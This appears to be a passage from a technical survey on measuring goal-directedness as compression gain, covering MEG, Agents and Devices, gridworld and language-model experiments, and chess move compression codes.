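Compression gain counts the bits needed to describe the reward, which penalizes rewards that just copy the agent's actions. MacDermott and colleagues instead restrict what the reward can depend on. A reward that depends on states and not on actions can't simply assign a high value to each action the agent took.

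This restriction means that the complexity of the reward isn't counted, and one of their theorems shows the effect. If an agent's decisions influence a later outcome only through an earlier one, the agent's score for the earlier outcome is at least as high as its score for the later one. They conclude that an agent that is goal-directed about next week must also be goal-directed about tomorrow, which helps an observer who can't wait a week. But a reward for tomorrow may have to assign a value to every situation the agent could be in. In chess, for example, "win the game" is a short goal, while a list of values for every position after the next move is very long. MEG scores the list at least as high as the short goal. Compression gain would be higher for the short goal unless the list predicted the moves much better.

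### The mouse against an action table

The mouse's score of 0.28 bits per decision is the saving from predicting its moves with the goal instead of a random policy. An action table that takes the cheese's position as input has two rows, one for each side. With enough data, the table settles at 80% left when the cheese is on the left and 80% right when it is on the right, and it then predicts the mouse exactly as well as the goal does.

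The only lasting difference between the goal code and this table is that the goal code has one free parameter to fit and the table has two. Each parameter adds about half of log2 n bits to the code length after n decisions, so the goal code saves a total of half of log2 n bits, plus or minus a constant.

The exact lengths below assume that the cheese is on each side half the time and that the mouse gets it 80% of the time, whichever side it is on. Both codes give equal weight to all possible frequencies. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the mouse can only prefer getting the cheese, prefer avoiding it, or have no preference. Since β can be negative, the first two count as one, which leaves two options, so naming the reward takes 1 bit.

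| Decisions | Random-policy code | Action table | Goal code | Gain over random policy | Gain over action table |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.0 bits | 9.8 bits | 10.0 bits | 0.0 bits | −0.1 bits |
| 100 | 100.0 bits | 77.9 bits | 76.5 bits | 23.5 bits | 1.3 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000.0 bits | 730.9 bits | 727.9 bits | 272.1 bits | 3.0 bits |
| 10,000 | 10,000.0 bits | 7,231.6 bits | 7,226.9 bits | 2,773.1 bits | 4.6 bits |

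After 10,000 decisions, the goal saves 2,773 bits over a random policy and fewer than 5 over the table. It saves bits over the table because it implies that the two rows mirror each other, so one number can replace two. If the cheese could be in any of 100 places, each with its own row, the table would have 100 numbers to learn instead of 2, and the goal's saving over the table would eventually grow 99 times as fast with log2 n.

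### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG on CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the top row between them is a cliff. With probability 0.3, wind pushes the agent one square above where its action would take it. The reward is +10 at the goal, −10 on each cliff square and −1 on every other square. The team computed each policy's MEG twice, once with this reward and once with the best reward found using a small neural network.

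One experiment made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, along the top row and the last column. The agent followed an optimal policy each time. The scores are in nats per episode.

| Goal squares | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

An easier goal lowers the score for the true reward because more policies achieve the goal. When several moves are equally good, the planner divides its probability among them, so it predicts the agent's actual move less well. If the goal covered the whole grid, every policy would be optimal and the score would be zero. However, the score rises slightly when the goal grows from three squares to four.

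The score for the best reward found stays high because the agent's behaviour hardly changes. The agent heads for the nearest goal squares, and maps of where it spends its time show that it aims for the same small area whether the goal has one square or four. A reward for that area alone predicts the agent much better than the reward it was optimal for, by 16.5 nats (23.8 bits) per episode with four goal squares. If a reward for a single square did as well as the network's, it would save more bits in the first episode than the 5.3 needed to specify one of 40 squares.

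With a single goal square, the search did worse than the true reward, averaging 34.3 nats against 37.8. The search's score varied by about 2.6 nats between runs. If the network can represent the true reward, the search failed to find it, so the gap illustrates why such scores are only lower bounds.

In the other experiment, the agent followed epsilon-greedy policies. The last column below is an estimate, not taken from the paper, of how much an epsilon-greedy planner would save if given the true reward. It assumes four possible moves, a single best move on every square, and 28 decisions per episode, the fewest that could give a score of 37.8 nats. It also assumes that epsilon is the total probability of the three other moves.

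| Epsilon | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward found | Estimate for an epsilon-greedy planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 | 26.6 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 | 2.0 |

As MacDermott and colleagues expected, both measured scores fall as the policy becomes more random. The score for the true reward drops sharply at the start, from 37.8 nats for an agent that never errs to 2.4 nats for one that errs on a tenth of its moves.

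The likely reason is that the model assumes a soft-optimal planner, while the agent is epsilon-greedy. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward, whereas an epsilon-greedy agent is as likely to step off the cliff as to take a harmless detour. At the best β, the model's total reward must match the agent's. A few falls lower the agent's total so much that only near-random soft-optimal policies match it, and these predict the agent's many correct moves badly. With the right kind of planner, the same reward function would save about 26.6 nats, so the choice of planner accounts for about 24 nats (35 bits) per episode in this example.

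The free reward recovers nearly all of this loss, scoring 26.1 nats (37.7 bits) at epsilon = 0.1. It can do so by changing how bad each square is until the agent's mistakes lose little reward. The high score therefore shows that some reward reproduces the policy under a soft-optimal planner, but this reward may differ considerably from the one the agent pursued. Describing the reward also takes bits, which MEG doesn't count. Even a reward that only labelled each of the 40 squares as good or bad would need 40 bits, more than the 37.7 bits that the best reward saves in one episode. Over 100 episodes it would save about 3,770 bits, and the 40 bits would hardly matter.

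At epsilon = 0.9, the agent makes the best move less often than a random policy would. An observer could use this to predict the agent's moves, for an estimated gain of 2.0 nats. The search found a gain of only 0.09 nats, so either it missed a suitable reward or no reward over squares describes an agent that avoids the best move and otherwise moves at random.

MacDermott and colleagues warn that two almost identical policies can get very different scores. Suppose two agents differ only in which way they turn at the first fork. One enters a corridor where either agent would head straight for the exit, so it gets a high score. The other enters a hall where either would wander, so it gets a low score. Any compression gain has this limitation because it only measures behaviour in the states the agent visited.

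### Averaging over random rewards

MEG picks the best reward and doesn't charge for the choice. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, average over rewards instead. They score a complete policy by the ratio

G(π) = P(π | random reward)/P(π | uniform choice)

G is the probability of getting a policy by optimizing for random rewards, divided by the probability of getting it by choosing a random action in each state. The random rewards are between −1 and 1, one for each transition between states. The base-2 logarithm of G is the compression gain, which is the number of bits saved by encoding the policy with a mixture over rewards (the goal code) instead of a uniform code. The main example has 10 states and 4 actions, so there are 4^10 policies and the uniform code takes 20 bits for each. If a policy is optimal for one in a thousand random reward functions,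 the goal code takes about 10 bits and the gain is also about 10 bits.

Counting all the rewards that make a policy optimal is impractical, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier on equal numbers of random policies and policies derived from rewards. They calculate G = q/(1 − q), where q is the classifier's probability that a policy came from a reward. A probability of 0.9 gives G = 9, which is a gain of log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits. In 10,000 small environments, the most useful clue was whether the policy stays in the same state forever. Policies derived from rewards did so less often, and they reached states with more exits.

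This depended on every state in the environment having an action that led back to itself. When Xu and Rivera made the transitions completely random and solved for 10,000 random rewards, no optimal policy appeared more than three times. Uniform draws from a million policies would give similar counts. A reward with a separate number for every transition can make almost any policy optimal, so a goal code that averages over such rewards saves almost nothing.

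Xu and Rivera call uniformly drawn policies a "very poor baseline" for highly coherent ones. If the classifier separates the two kinds too easily, its probabilities are close to 0 or 1 and the ratio becomes unreliable. They suggest an intermediate step, which compares policies for sparse rewards (zero for most transitions) with policies for dense rewards, and then policies for dense rewards with uniformly drawn ones. The ratios multiply, so the gains in bits add. However, their classifiers were not good enough to separate policies for sparse rewards from policies for dense ones.

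### Choosing a task from demonstrations

*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) uses the comparison with a random policy to choose between goals. Its goals are task specifications that an agent either satisfies or fails over a whole episode. This allows goals that depend on history, such as drying off after stepping in water.

In their experiment, an agent on an 8-by-8 grid has ten steps to reach a recharging square without touching lava. If it steps in water, it must visit a drying square before recharging. On each move it has a 1 in 32 chance of slipping to the left. The observer sees six demonstrations, one of which fails because the agent keeps slipping, and doesn't know which one failed. The table gives the log-probability of the demonstrated moves under each specification, minus their log-probability under a random policy.

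| Specification | Advantage over a random policy |
|---|---|
| Avoid lava | −22 nats |
| Recharge | 5 nats |
| Don't recharge while wet | −10 nats |
| Avoid lava and recharge | 4 nats |
| Avoid lava and don't recharge while wet | −2 nats |
| Recharge, but not while wet | 15 nats |
| All three | 27 nats |

The true task scores 12 nats, or 17 bits, higher than the runner-up. Its total advantage over the random policy is 39 bits, out of at most 120 for six demonstrations of ten moves. Naming one of eight specifications, including the empty one that any behaviour satisfies, takes 3 bits, so the compression gain is about 36 bits. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia mostly leave out the bits needed to name a specification, but they consider good prior probabilities for specifications essential to avoid overfitting.

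Unlike MEG, these scores can be negative. Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia set the agent's competence so that the model satisfies each specification as often as the demonstrations did. When moves have random outcomes, this may not give the shortest code for a small set of demonstrations. For instance, an agent that passes close to lava and happens not to slip has avoided it, but a model that almost always avoids lava would have kept further away.

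The results also depend heavily on how realistic the planner is. In a second example, an agent must reach a yellow square and avoid red ones, but it slips and fails. Under an older method that in effect lets the agent foresee when it will slip, the true task explains the moves 3.17 nats worse than a random policy does. With a planner that can't foresee slips, the true task becomes more than three times as likely as the alternatives, including a random policy.

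### A language model on larger and larger grids

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests how closely a language model follows the optimal policy as the environment grows. The agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. It receives the whole grid as text, with one symbol per square, and chooses one move at a time. The grids range from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, with six wall densities, from open floors to mazes. Each combination of size and density has ten grids, and the agent attempts each grid ten times. An attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal or has made 1.5 times as many moves as the shortest route requires.

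The paper reports the share of moves that were optimal. The third column below converts this share into the bits per move that an epsilon-greedy goal code would save over a random policy if every square had a single best move. This conversion is not from the paper.

| Grid | Optimal moves | Estimated saving per move | Wrong moves that fit the agent's decoded map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 1.78 bits | 48.3% |
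| 9 by 9 | 95.2% | 1.65 bits | 42.4% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 1.12 bits | 74.2% |
| 13 by 13 | 79.4% | 0.94 bits | 64.5% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 0.92 bits | 60.1% |

The saving per move falls by almost half, but larger grids have longer routes. If route length is proportional to grid width, routes on the largest grid are about twice as long as on the smallest, so the total saving per route is nearly the same. The agent would then seem less goal-directed on larger grids when measured by the average saving per move, while a total like MEG would hardly change.

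Neither figure shows whether the agent is trying less hard or finding the task more difficult. Walls have a similar effect to size, with all moves optimal on open grids but only 66.6% optimal in mazes. An agent that wants to reach the goal but misreads the maze makes the same wrong turns as one that doesn't care, so distance from the optimal policy depends on both the agent's ability and its goal.

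To test whether the agent's errors came from a mistaken map or from the lack of a goal, the researchers trained a small neural network to reconstruct the agent's map of the grid from its internal activations. On average, 57.9% of the agent's wrong moves were optimal on the reconstructed map, which suggests that many errors came from a mistaken map.

The percentage is weaker evidence than it appears. If both maps had one best move per square, a randomly chosen wrong move would fit the decoded map up to a third of the time. In mazes, where ties for the best move are rarest, the figure is 37.4%, barely above a third. The highest figure, 88.4%, comes from grids with few walls, where several moves are often equally good, so a match by chance is more likely. The decoded map is also imprecise, especially about walls, and the agent's moves fit the real grid better than they fit the decoded map.

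*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures goal-directedness separately from ability, using only the model's behavior. It measures the abilities a task needs, such as judging the height of blocks before building a tower, and estimates how well an agent with those abilities could perform. The agent scores 0 if it performs like a random policy and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities, so an agent with poor abilities can still score 1. A score above 1 means that the observer underestimated the agent's abilities.

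An observer measuring compression gain could apply the same idea by giving the planner the agent's limitations. A planner that misjudged heights or misread walls as often as the agent does would better predict the agent's mistakes, which would shorten the goal code. The observer would have to either count the bits that describe these limitations or treat them as side information and give them to the baseline too.

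Comparing a language model with a random policy also doesn't show whether the model has a goal or only a habit, such as usually moving up and to the right. The grid study provides some evidence on this. The researchers reflected, rotated, and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. They compared 300 pairs of original and altered grids for each change and found no significant difference in performance. A model that only preferred certain directions would have failed when the start and goal were swapped.

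In another test, the agent showed a bias that the stated goal doesn't explain. When the grid contained a key but no door, the agent picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards it. Adding the key to the reward would shorten the description of these errors. But only 2.8% of the moves were wrong, so the saving is about 0.015 bits per move if one of the three possible wrong moves leads towards the key each time.

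## Experiments that compare a goal with a reactive model

A goal may predict behaviour better than a random policy but no better than a simple habit. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau and colleagues tested for this by comparing a goal code with a learned reactive model, which predicts a system's next move from what is directly in front of it. The system was a triangle that the experimenter could steer along any path on a small grid with walls and four balloons (red, green, blue and magenta). For each path, they calculated one code length for "devices", which react to their surroundings, and one for "agents", which try to reach a balloon.

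### The device model

A device chooses its move based on its last move and what is in the next cell in that direction. The cell can be empty, a wall or one of the four balloons. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 contexts. For example, one device follows walls by going straight while the cell ahead is empty and turning when it is a wall.

Orseau and colleagues do not look for the best device. In each context they average over all possible action frequencies with equal weight, as the action-frequency model did on the twenty-step route. If the system has been in a context n times and chose the four moves k₁, k₂, k₃ and k₄ times, that context adds

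ln[(n + 3)!/(3! k₁! k₂! k₃! k₄!)]

nats to the code length. Contexts that never occur add nothing.

The paper lists the counts for a path of random moves, so a reader can check the calculation. After a move down with an empty cell ahead, the system went up twice, down twice, left three times and right eight times. These 15 moves take 20.82 nats, compared with 20.79 (15 × ln 4) under a random policy. After a move up with a wall ahead, it went right all four times, which takes 3.56 nats, compared with 5.55 under a random policy. The totals for the eight contexts that occurred add up to 141.64 nats, which matches the figure in the paper. These contexts contain 99 moves, although the path had 100 steps, probably because the first move has no previous move.

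### The agent model

An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. The reward is 1 at that balloon and 0 everywhere else, and later rewards count for less, so the best moves are those on a shortest route. The planner knows the whole map and the system's position. It is epsilon-greedy, and Orseau and colleagues average over epsilon. For a path of T moves with e errors, the code length for one balloon is

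ln(T + 1) + ln C(T, e) + Σ ln(size of the group the move came from)

The first two terms give the number of errors and where they occurred. The last term specifies each move within its group, which is either the best moves from that square or all the others. A move adds zero to this term if it was the only best move, ln 2 if it was one of two equally good best moves, and ln 3 if it was a mistake where only one move was best.

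The agent model averages the probabilities for the four balloons with equal weight. This adds at most ln 4, or about 1.4 nats, to the code length for the best balloon, so the total already includes the information needed to specify the goal. The difference between the two totals is therefore a compression gain that accounts for the parameters of both models.

### From a gain to a probability

Orseau and colleagues report their results as the probability that the system is an agent. They start with equal odds, and Bayes' rule then gives

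P(agent) = 1/(1 + 2^−gain)

where the gain is the device's code length minus the agent's, in bits. Each bit of gain doubles the odds. A gain of zero gives 50%, one bit gives 67% and ten bits give 99.9%.

Unlike the gain, the probability that a system is an agent depends on the starting odds. The direct route to the magenta balloon has a gain of 9.9 bits, so the paper's probability rounds to 1.00. For the same path, an observer who expected only one system in a thousand to be an agent would arrive at a probability of about 49%.

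### Results on five paths

The device and agent columns below are in nats. The random-policy column, which is not from the paper, is the number of steps multiplied by ln 4, for the paths whose length the paper gives.

| Path | Steps | Device | Agent | Random policy | Gain of the goal over the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 25 | 18.08 | 37.48 | 34.7 | −28.0 bits |
| Following walls | not given | 26.09 | 43.33 | – | −24.9 bits |
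| Random moves | 100 | 141.64 | 144.11 | 138.6 | −3.6 bits |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | not given | 18.16 | 11.31 | – | 9.9 bits |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 66 | 83.53 | 72.04 | 91.5 | 16.6 bits |

The paper's figure of 18.01 for the device on the circles looks like a misprint for 18.08. A system that circles through four squares makes its 25 moves in four contexts, with 6, 6, 6 and 7 moves in each, and always makes the same move in a given context. The formula then gives 18.08, which also fits the paper's reported difference of 19.40.

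On the circles, the goal code is 2.8 nats longer than the random-policy code. Each loop brings the system back to where it started, so half of its moves take it closer to any given balloon and half take it further away. Treating a balloon as the goal therefore doesn't help predict the path, but the goal code still has to specify one and describe the errors.

Both models predict the random moves worse than chance, the device model by 3.0 nats and the agent model by 5.5. The paper still gives a 92% probability that the system is a device, because the calculation includes only two explanations and one can get a high probability even when both fit badly. If the random policy is added as a third explanation and all three start with equal probability, the probabilities become about 95% for random, 5% for device and less than 1% for agent.

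The gain is larger for the slow route than for the direct one, though the system pursues its goal less well. The system took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, and the shortest route takes 36. On a grid, each successful move changes the distance to the balloon by one, so if the system never walked into a wall, it made 51 moves towards the balloon and 15 away from it. Describing those 15 errors takes up to 54 of the 72.04 nats, and naming the balloon takes 1.4. Most of the rest presumably describes choices between equally good moves. The device does even worse because the winding route has few consistent reactions for it to learn. Over the 66 moves, it saves only 8 nats compared with a random policy. Orseau and colleagues similarly say that the difficulty of reaching the balloon makes up for the detours.

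The direct route is easier for a device to describe. If the other three balloons add almost nothing to the average, the formula gives 11.31 nats for either 19 faultless moves with ten two-way ties or 39 faultless moves with nine. A random policy would need 26.3 nats in the first case and 54.1 in the second, so a measure that uses that baseline, such as maximum entropy goal-directedness, would clearly favor the goal in both cases. But in the first case the reactive model achieves more than half of the saving over the random policy without any goal.

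### When the system changes its mind

On the sixth path, the system heads for one balloon but turns towards the green one before it arrives. (The paper calls the first balloon magenta, but its discussion of the route fits blue better.) Encoding the actions takes 64.5 nats with the device model and 92.1 with a single fixed goal, because half the path is a detour whichever balloon the observer chooses as the goal. The system therefore looks like a device, by a margin of 27.7 nats, or 40 bits.

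Orseau and colleagues then let the agent change goals. At step t, the model draws a new goal from the four with probability 1/(t + 1) and otherwise keeps the current one. This shortens the agent model's code to 30.3 nats, which is now 34.2 nats (49 bits) shorter than the device model's. The path, the balloons and the device model are unchanged.

Encoding a change of goal at step 20 takes ln 21 + ln 4, or 4.4 nats. Each correct prediction saves up to 1.4 nats compared with a random policy, so a new goal has to predict at least four moves correctly before it shortens the code. A model that changed goals at every step could fit almost any path, but each switch would take more than the ln 4 nats that a random policy needs to encode the move. Orseau and colleagues can therefore say that a system that switches goals is still an agent as long as it does so rarely.

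The reversal supports the view in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such measures only show how well a formal model fits a system. It also shows that an observer can tilt the comparison as easily by improving the goal code as by weakening the baseline. The paper uses the switching model only for this path, saying that it makes little difference on the others, and gives devices no equivalent way to change their rules partway through. An observer who tries several planners and reports the best should add the logarithm of their number to the goal code. For two planners this adds 0.7 nats, which is small compared with 34.2. But the direct route's gain of 6.85 nats would disappear if the observer had chosen from about 940 planners.

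The list of goals also needs to be chosen carefully, because a longer list reduces the gain. With four hand-picked balloons, naming the goal takes 1.4 nats. If any of 100 squares could be the goal, naming it would take 4.6 nats, and the gain on the direct route would fall from 6.85 to about 3.6 nats.

Adding a single empty goal, with zero reward everywhere, could reverse the result for random moves. All four moves are equally good under this goal, so the planner gives each a probability of 1/4, needs no error rate, and is identical to a random policy. With this reward as a fifth goal, the agent's code for the random moves falls to about 140.2 nats, below the device's 141.6, and the probability of "agent" rises from 8% to about 80%. Comparing both models with a random policy reveals the problem, because the new agent code is still longer than the random policy's 138.6 nats.

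### A change of goal or a change of belief?

Some systems change direction while pursuing a single goal, but the switching model assumes that their goal has changed. In one test in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, a language model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door. It reached the goal in all 100 attempts, and 98.7% of its moves were optimal. The planner in *Agents and Devices* tracks only the system's row and column, so it would have to treat the key and the final square as two goals. A planner that also tracked whether the agent held the key could predict the whole route from the final goal, without encoding a switch.

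Beliefs can have the same effect. An agent that expects a prize at one of two balloons may head for the first, learn on the way that the prize isn't there, and turn to the second. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) develops a theory that covers such cases. McGregor also co-wrote *Agents and Devices*. The theory describes a system by a goal and the environment the system supposedly believes it is in, which may differ from the real one. The system acts as if it were maximising the probability of succeeding at least once.

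They prove that if a system's behaviour is optimal for some goal and set of beliefs, its later behaviour is optimal for an updated version of them. The update accounts for what the system has observed and assumes that the system has not yet succeeded, even if it has. An agent that reaches one balloon and then goes on to the next can therefore have had the same goal throughout.

McGregor and colleagues show that every system has at least a trivial description in terms of goals and beliefs. For every deterministic system, some description of this kind makes its behaviour the only optimal one. The wall-follower is deterministic, so its behaviour is uniquely optimal for some goal in some imagined environment. Such a description always exists, as the copying reward does, so the test is whether it is shorter than "turn when there is a wall ahead". McGregor and colleagues' theory does not compare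 these lengths, and *Agents and Devices* compares them only with the beliefs fixed to the true map.

### Was the comparison fair?

The agent model has more side information than the device model. Its planner has access to the system's position and the location of every wall and balloon, while the device model gets only one cell and one past move. A fair baseline would have the same information, so some of the agent model's success could come from the map. The map could explain part of the gain on the direct and slow routes, but not the paths where the agent model did worse than the device model, since it had the whole map there too.

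An action table with a row for each square would give the device its location, but would not help on the direct route. A shortest route never revisits a square, so the table needs n ln 4 nats for n moves, the same as a random policy, just as it did on the twenty-step route. If the direct route had 19 moves, the table would need 26.3 nats, compared with 18.16 for the device without location information.

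Revisiting a square shortens the table's code only if the system makes the same move there again. The second move from a square takes 0.9 nats if it repeats the first and 1.6 nats if it doesn't. On the circles, where the system always makes the same move from a given square, the table's code is 18.08 nats long, the same as the device's. On the slow route, a system that backs out of a dead end leaves the same squares in different directions, which makes the table's code even longer.

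A better way to strengthen the device would be to record moves relative to the direction of travel, as forward, left, right or back. The model uses compass directions, so it has to learn "turn left" separately for each direction of travel. With relative directions, the circles need only one context, in which the system makes the same turn 25 times, and the code falls from 18.08 to 8.1 nats. A 36-move walk along the walls, with eight moves straight on in each direction and one turn at each of four corners, takes 26.0 nats in compass directions, close to the 26.09 in the paper, and 12.3 nats in relative directions.

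This change would widen the device's lead on the circles and along the walls. On the random moves, it would shrink the device's lead over the agent from 2.5 nats to 1.2, because the published counts give a device code length of about 142.9 nats in relative directions instead of 141.64. The effect on the two paths that favour the goal depends on how regular their turns are, which the published code lengths do not show. The result for the direct route would be the easiest to overturn, because the device's code would need to be only 6.85 nats shorter to match the goal's.

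A second check would keep the map and planner but place the balloons at random. Most of the gain would come from the map if these balloons predicted the direct route nearly as well as the magenta one, and from the goal if they did much worse. This test would not require any change to the device.

### Six paths on one small map

The evidence consists of six short paths, most of them designed to illustrate a kind of behaviour. The experimenters had decided beforehand what the system was doing, so the results show that the method gives the expected answer in clear cases, but not how often it would be right about an unfamiliar system. They also don't show how much the gain would vary between similar paths, because there is only one path of each kind, on one small map with four candidate goals. Orseau and colleagues describe the experiments as simple and suggest comparing the method's answers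 with human judgements as a next step.

There seems to be no published replication of *Agents and Devices*, and no larger study that compares a goal with a learned reactive model. MacDermott and colleagues call *Agents and Devices* the work most closely related to theirs, but they compare the goal with a random policy. The language-model study has far more data but no reactive model either, although an observer could apply both models from *Agents and Devices* to its records. Over the 3,000 attempts in the study's main experiment, the reactive model would need to learn its 24 contexts only once, so it would be a much stronger alternative to the goal than it is on a single path.

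Xu and Rivera came closest to running a larger version. They regard their uniformly drawn policies as a rough substitute for devices. One of their environments was Taxi, a standard test in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drops them off, with 500 states and six actions. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards and 50 on dense ones, and here their classifiers did learn to tell the two groups apart.

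The classifiers did less well at recognising purposeful driving. When Xu and Rivera changed 70 to 80 actions in each taxi policy so that the taxi got stuck in loops, the ratings stayed about the same. The ratings stayed the same even when they replaced every action with a different one, provided that the taxi stood still in the same states as before. They concluded that the classifiers were probably measuring how often a policy stays in place, and they called the Taxi results inconclusive. A goal-free baseline that could learn when the taxi stands still would have captured this pattern.

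## Recorded chess moves

Chess provides far more data than any gridworld experiment, and the players' goal is known: to win or at least draw. The environment is so large that players seldom reach the same position twice after the opening, so an action table has almost nothing to learn from. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) report in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that people play over a million games a day on Lichess, a free chess website. Lichess publishes its games with the players' ratings, which measure skill from past results. The average rating was 1525, and a tenth of players were above 2000.

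The planner is harder to supply than the goal. Nobody can calculate perfect play from an ordinary position, so a goal code has to rely on a chess engine. This is a program that searches ahead and scores each move by how much it helps to win. The scores are estimates, usually measured in pawns, but the best engines play much better than any human.

### Storing a move by its place on a list

Programmers who wanted smaller databases have built several codes for chess moves. The simplest lists the legal moves in a fixed order and stores the chosen move's place in the list. On a sample of human games, this takes about 5.11 bits per move, according to the Chess Programming Wiki. It is the random-policy code with each move's length rounded up to a whole number of bits. With 33 legal moves, for example, it uses 6 bits, although log2 33 is only 5.04, so the exact random-policy code would average somewhat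 less than 5.11 bits. Positions with more than 64 legal moves, which need 7 bits, are rare. *Chess Move Compression* gives the record for a real game as 75 legal moves.

A code can save bits by putting likely moves near the top of the list and giving them shorter codewords. Lichess' *Developer update* describes the ordering the site adopted in 2018, which puts pawn promotions first, then captures. Moves that put a valuable piece on a square defended by a pawn rank lower, and a table of good squares for each piece determines most of the remaining order. A Huffman code then gives frequent list positions short codewords. The opening move 1. d4 takes 3 bits, equivalent to a probability of 1/8, and the average is about 4.4 bits per move. Lichess expected to save about 70 gigabytes on 680 million games, or roughly 100 bytes per game.

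*Compressing Chess Moves Even Further, To 3.7 Bits Per Move* replaces the Huffman coding in this method with arithmetic coding, which can use fractions of a bit. This made the output about 10% smaller. A program then made about 100,000 small random changes to the table of good squares and kept those that shortened the encoding of 10,000 opening lines.

| Code | Data | Bits per move |
|---|---|---|
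| Position on an unordered list of legal moves | A sample of human games | 5.11 |
| Position on Lichess's ordered list | Lichess games | about 4.4 |
| Ordered list tuned by trial and error | Opening lines | 3.7 |

These figures do not measure how much each refinement saves, because they come from different data. The third code was tuned to opening moves, which are the most conventional part of a game. Its author warns that Lichess's table may be better for complete games.

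It is also debatable whether the ordered lists are goal-free. They contain no reward and use no lookahead, but Lichess took its table of squares from a chess engine, and the rule about squares defended by pawns makes sense only for a player who wants to keep pieces. In the variant where the aim is to lose all one's pieces, that rule would put good moves near the bottom. The ordering therefore depends on the goal, by the test used earlier for direction and distance features, and part of any saving over the unordered list comes from knowing what players want.

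General-purpose compressors do much worse. In the forum discussion *Compression of chess databases*, phhnguyen reported that zip shrank a file of moves by only 10%. The original file used 6 to 8 bits per move, so the compressed file still used at least 5.4, more than it takes to pick a move from the list of legal moves. Another user suggested that zip does poorly because such compressors look for repeated bytes, and storing moves in units that aren't whole bytes hides the repetition.

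In *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025) used n-gram models, which are better suited to short habitual sequences. They divided players into seven skill groups and trained one model per group on half a million to three million games. Each model predicts a move from the previous four half-moves (a half-move is one player's turn). They then assigned each new game to the group whose model gave it the shortest code. Using the first 16 half-moves, this method chose the right group 31.7% of the time, against 14.3% by chance. With 100 half-moves, accuracy fell to 26.8%, because beginners and experts left the common patterns after the opening. The models have no information about the board or the rules and can even predict illegal moves, so a goal code that beat them in the middle of a game might do so because it uses the position.

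### Grandmasters under a code for ordinary players

The Lichess code gives an example of a baseline fitted to the wrong agents. Cognetta's *The Lichess Game Compressor's Analysis of Game 1 of the World Championships* runs it on the first game of the 2024 match between Gukesh and Ding. The commentary jokingly treats the compressor as a chess expert, but the numbers are real. Gukesh's 42 moves took 209 bits and Ding's took 219, or 4.98 and 5.21 bits per move. Gukesh played the compressor's top-ranked move six times and Ding twice.

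One knight move by Ding was 47th on a list of 49 and took 14 bits to encode, compared with 5.6 bits for an unordered list. The code length reflects only how rarely players choose a move so far down the list, so it doesn't support the commentary's description of the move as a catastrophic blunder. Ding won the game. Without that move, Ding's average would have been 5.0 bits, almost the same as Gukesh's.

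At the usual 4.4 bits per move, each player's moves would have taken about 185 bits. With the Lichess code as the baseline, the measured gain from the goal would therefore be 24 bits larger for one player and 34 bits larger for the other than for typical players with equally long goal codes. One game can't show how large the effect is for experts in general.

Cognetta also built a program that plays the move the compressor ranks as most likely. It has never won a game, so some knowledge of which moves players tend to make is not enough to play well.

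### Turning engine scores into probabilities

Compressing games with a program that plays chess goes back at least to Althöfer's *Compressing Chess Games with the Help of a Fast Deterministic Chess Program* (1990) and a longer treatment the next year, *Data Compression Using an Intelligent Generator*. The program must be deterministic so that the receiver can reproduce the sender's predictions exactly, and fast because both run it at every move. Computing time is still the practical obstacle. For the 3.7-bit code, its author considered ranking moves with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, but rejected it as far too slow.

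AlvaroBegue proposed a version that uses the moves' scores, not only their order. An engine searches ten half-moves deep to score each legal move, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This gives the soft-optimal policy, with the engine's estimates in place of the true values. Suppose a position has three legal moves, the second 0.1 pawns worse than the best and the third 0.5 pawns worse. With beta = 4 per pawn, the moves have probabilities of 55%, 37% and 7%, and take 0.85, 1.43 and 3.74 bits. A user in the same discussion predicted from unfinished tests that an engine-based code would need 3 to 3.5 bits per move.

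Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, fitted a planner of this kind to tournament games, to measure skill by the quality of moves instead of results. It has two settings. Sensitivity, s, governs how well the player notices small differences in value, and consistency, c, governs how often the player makes large mistakes. In the version that *stopped watches and data analytics* (2017) sets out, the probability of move i is

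p_i = p_1^exp(z_i), where z_i = (x_i/s)^c

Here p_1 is the probability of the best move and x_i is how much worse move i is, after scaling. Taking logarithms shows that move i takes exp(z_i) times as many bits to encode as the best move. A loss of half a pawn therefore multiplies the bits, whereas with softmax it adds the same number of bits in every position. As a result, a mistake takes more bits to encode in this model where the best move was hard to find than where it was obvious.

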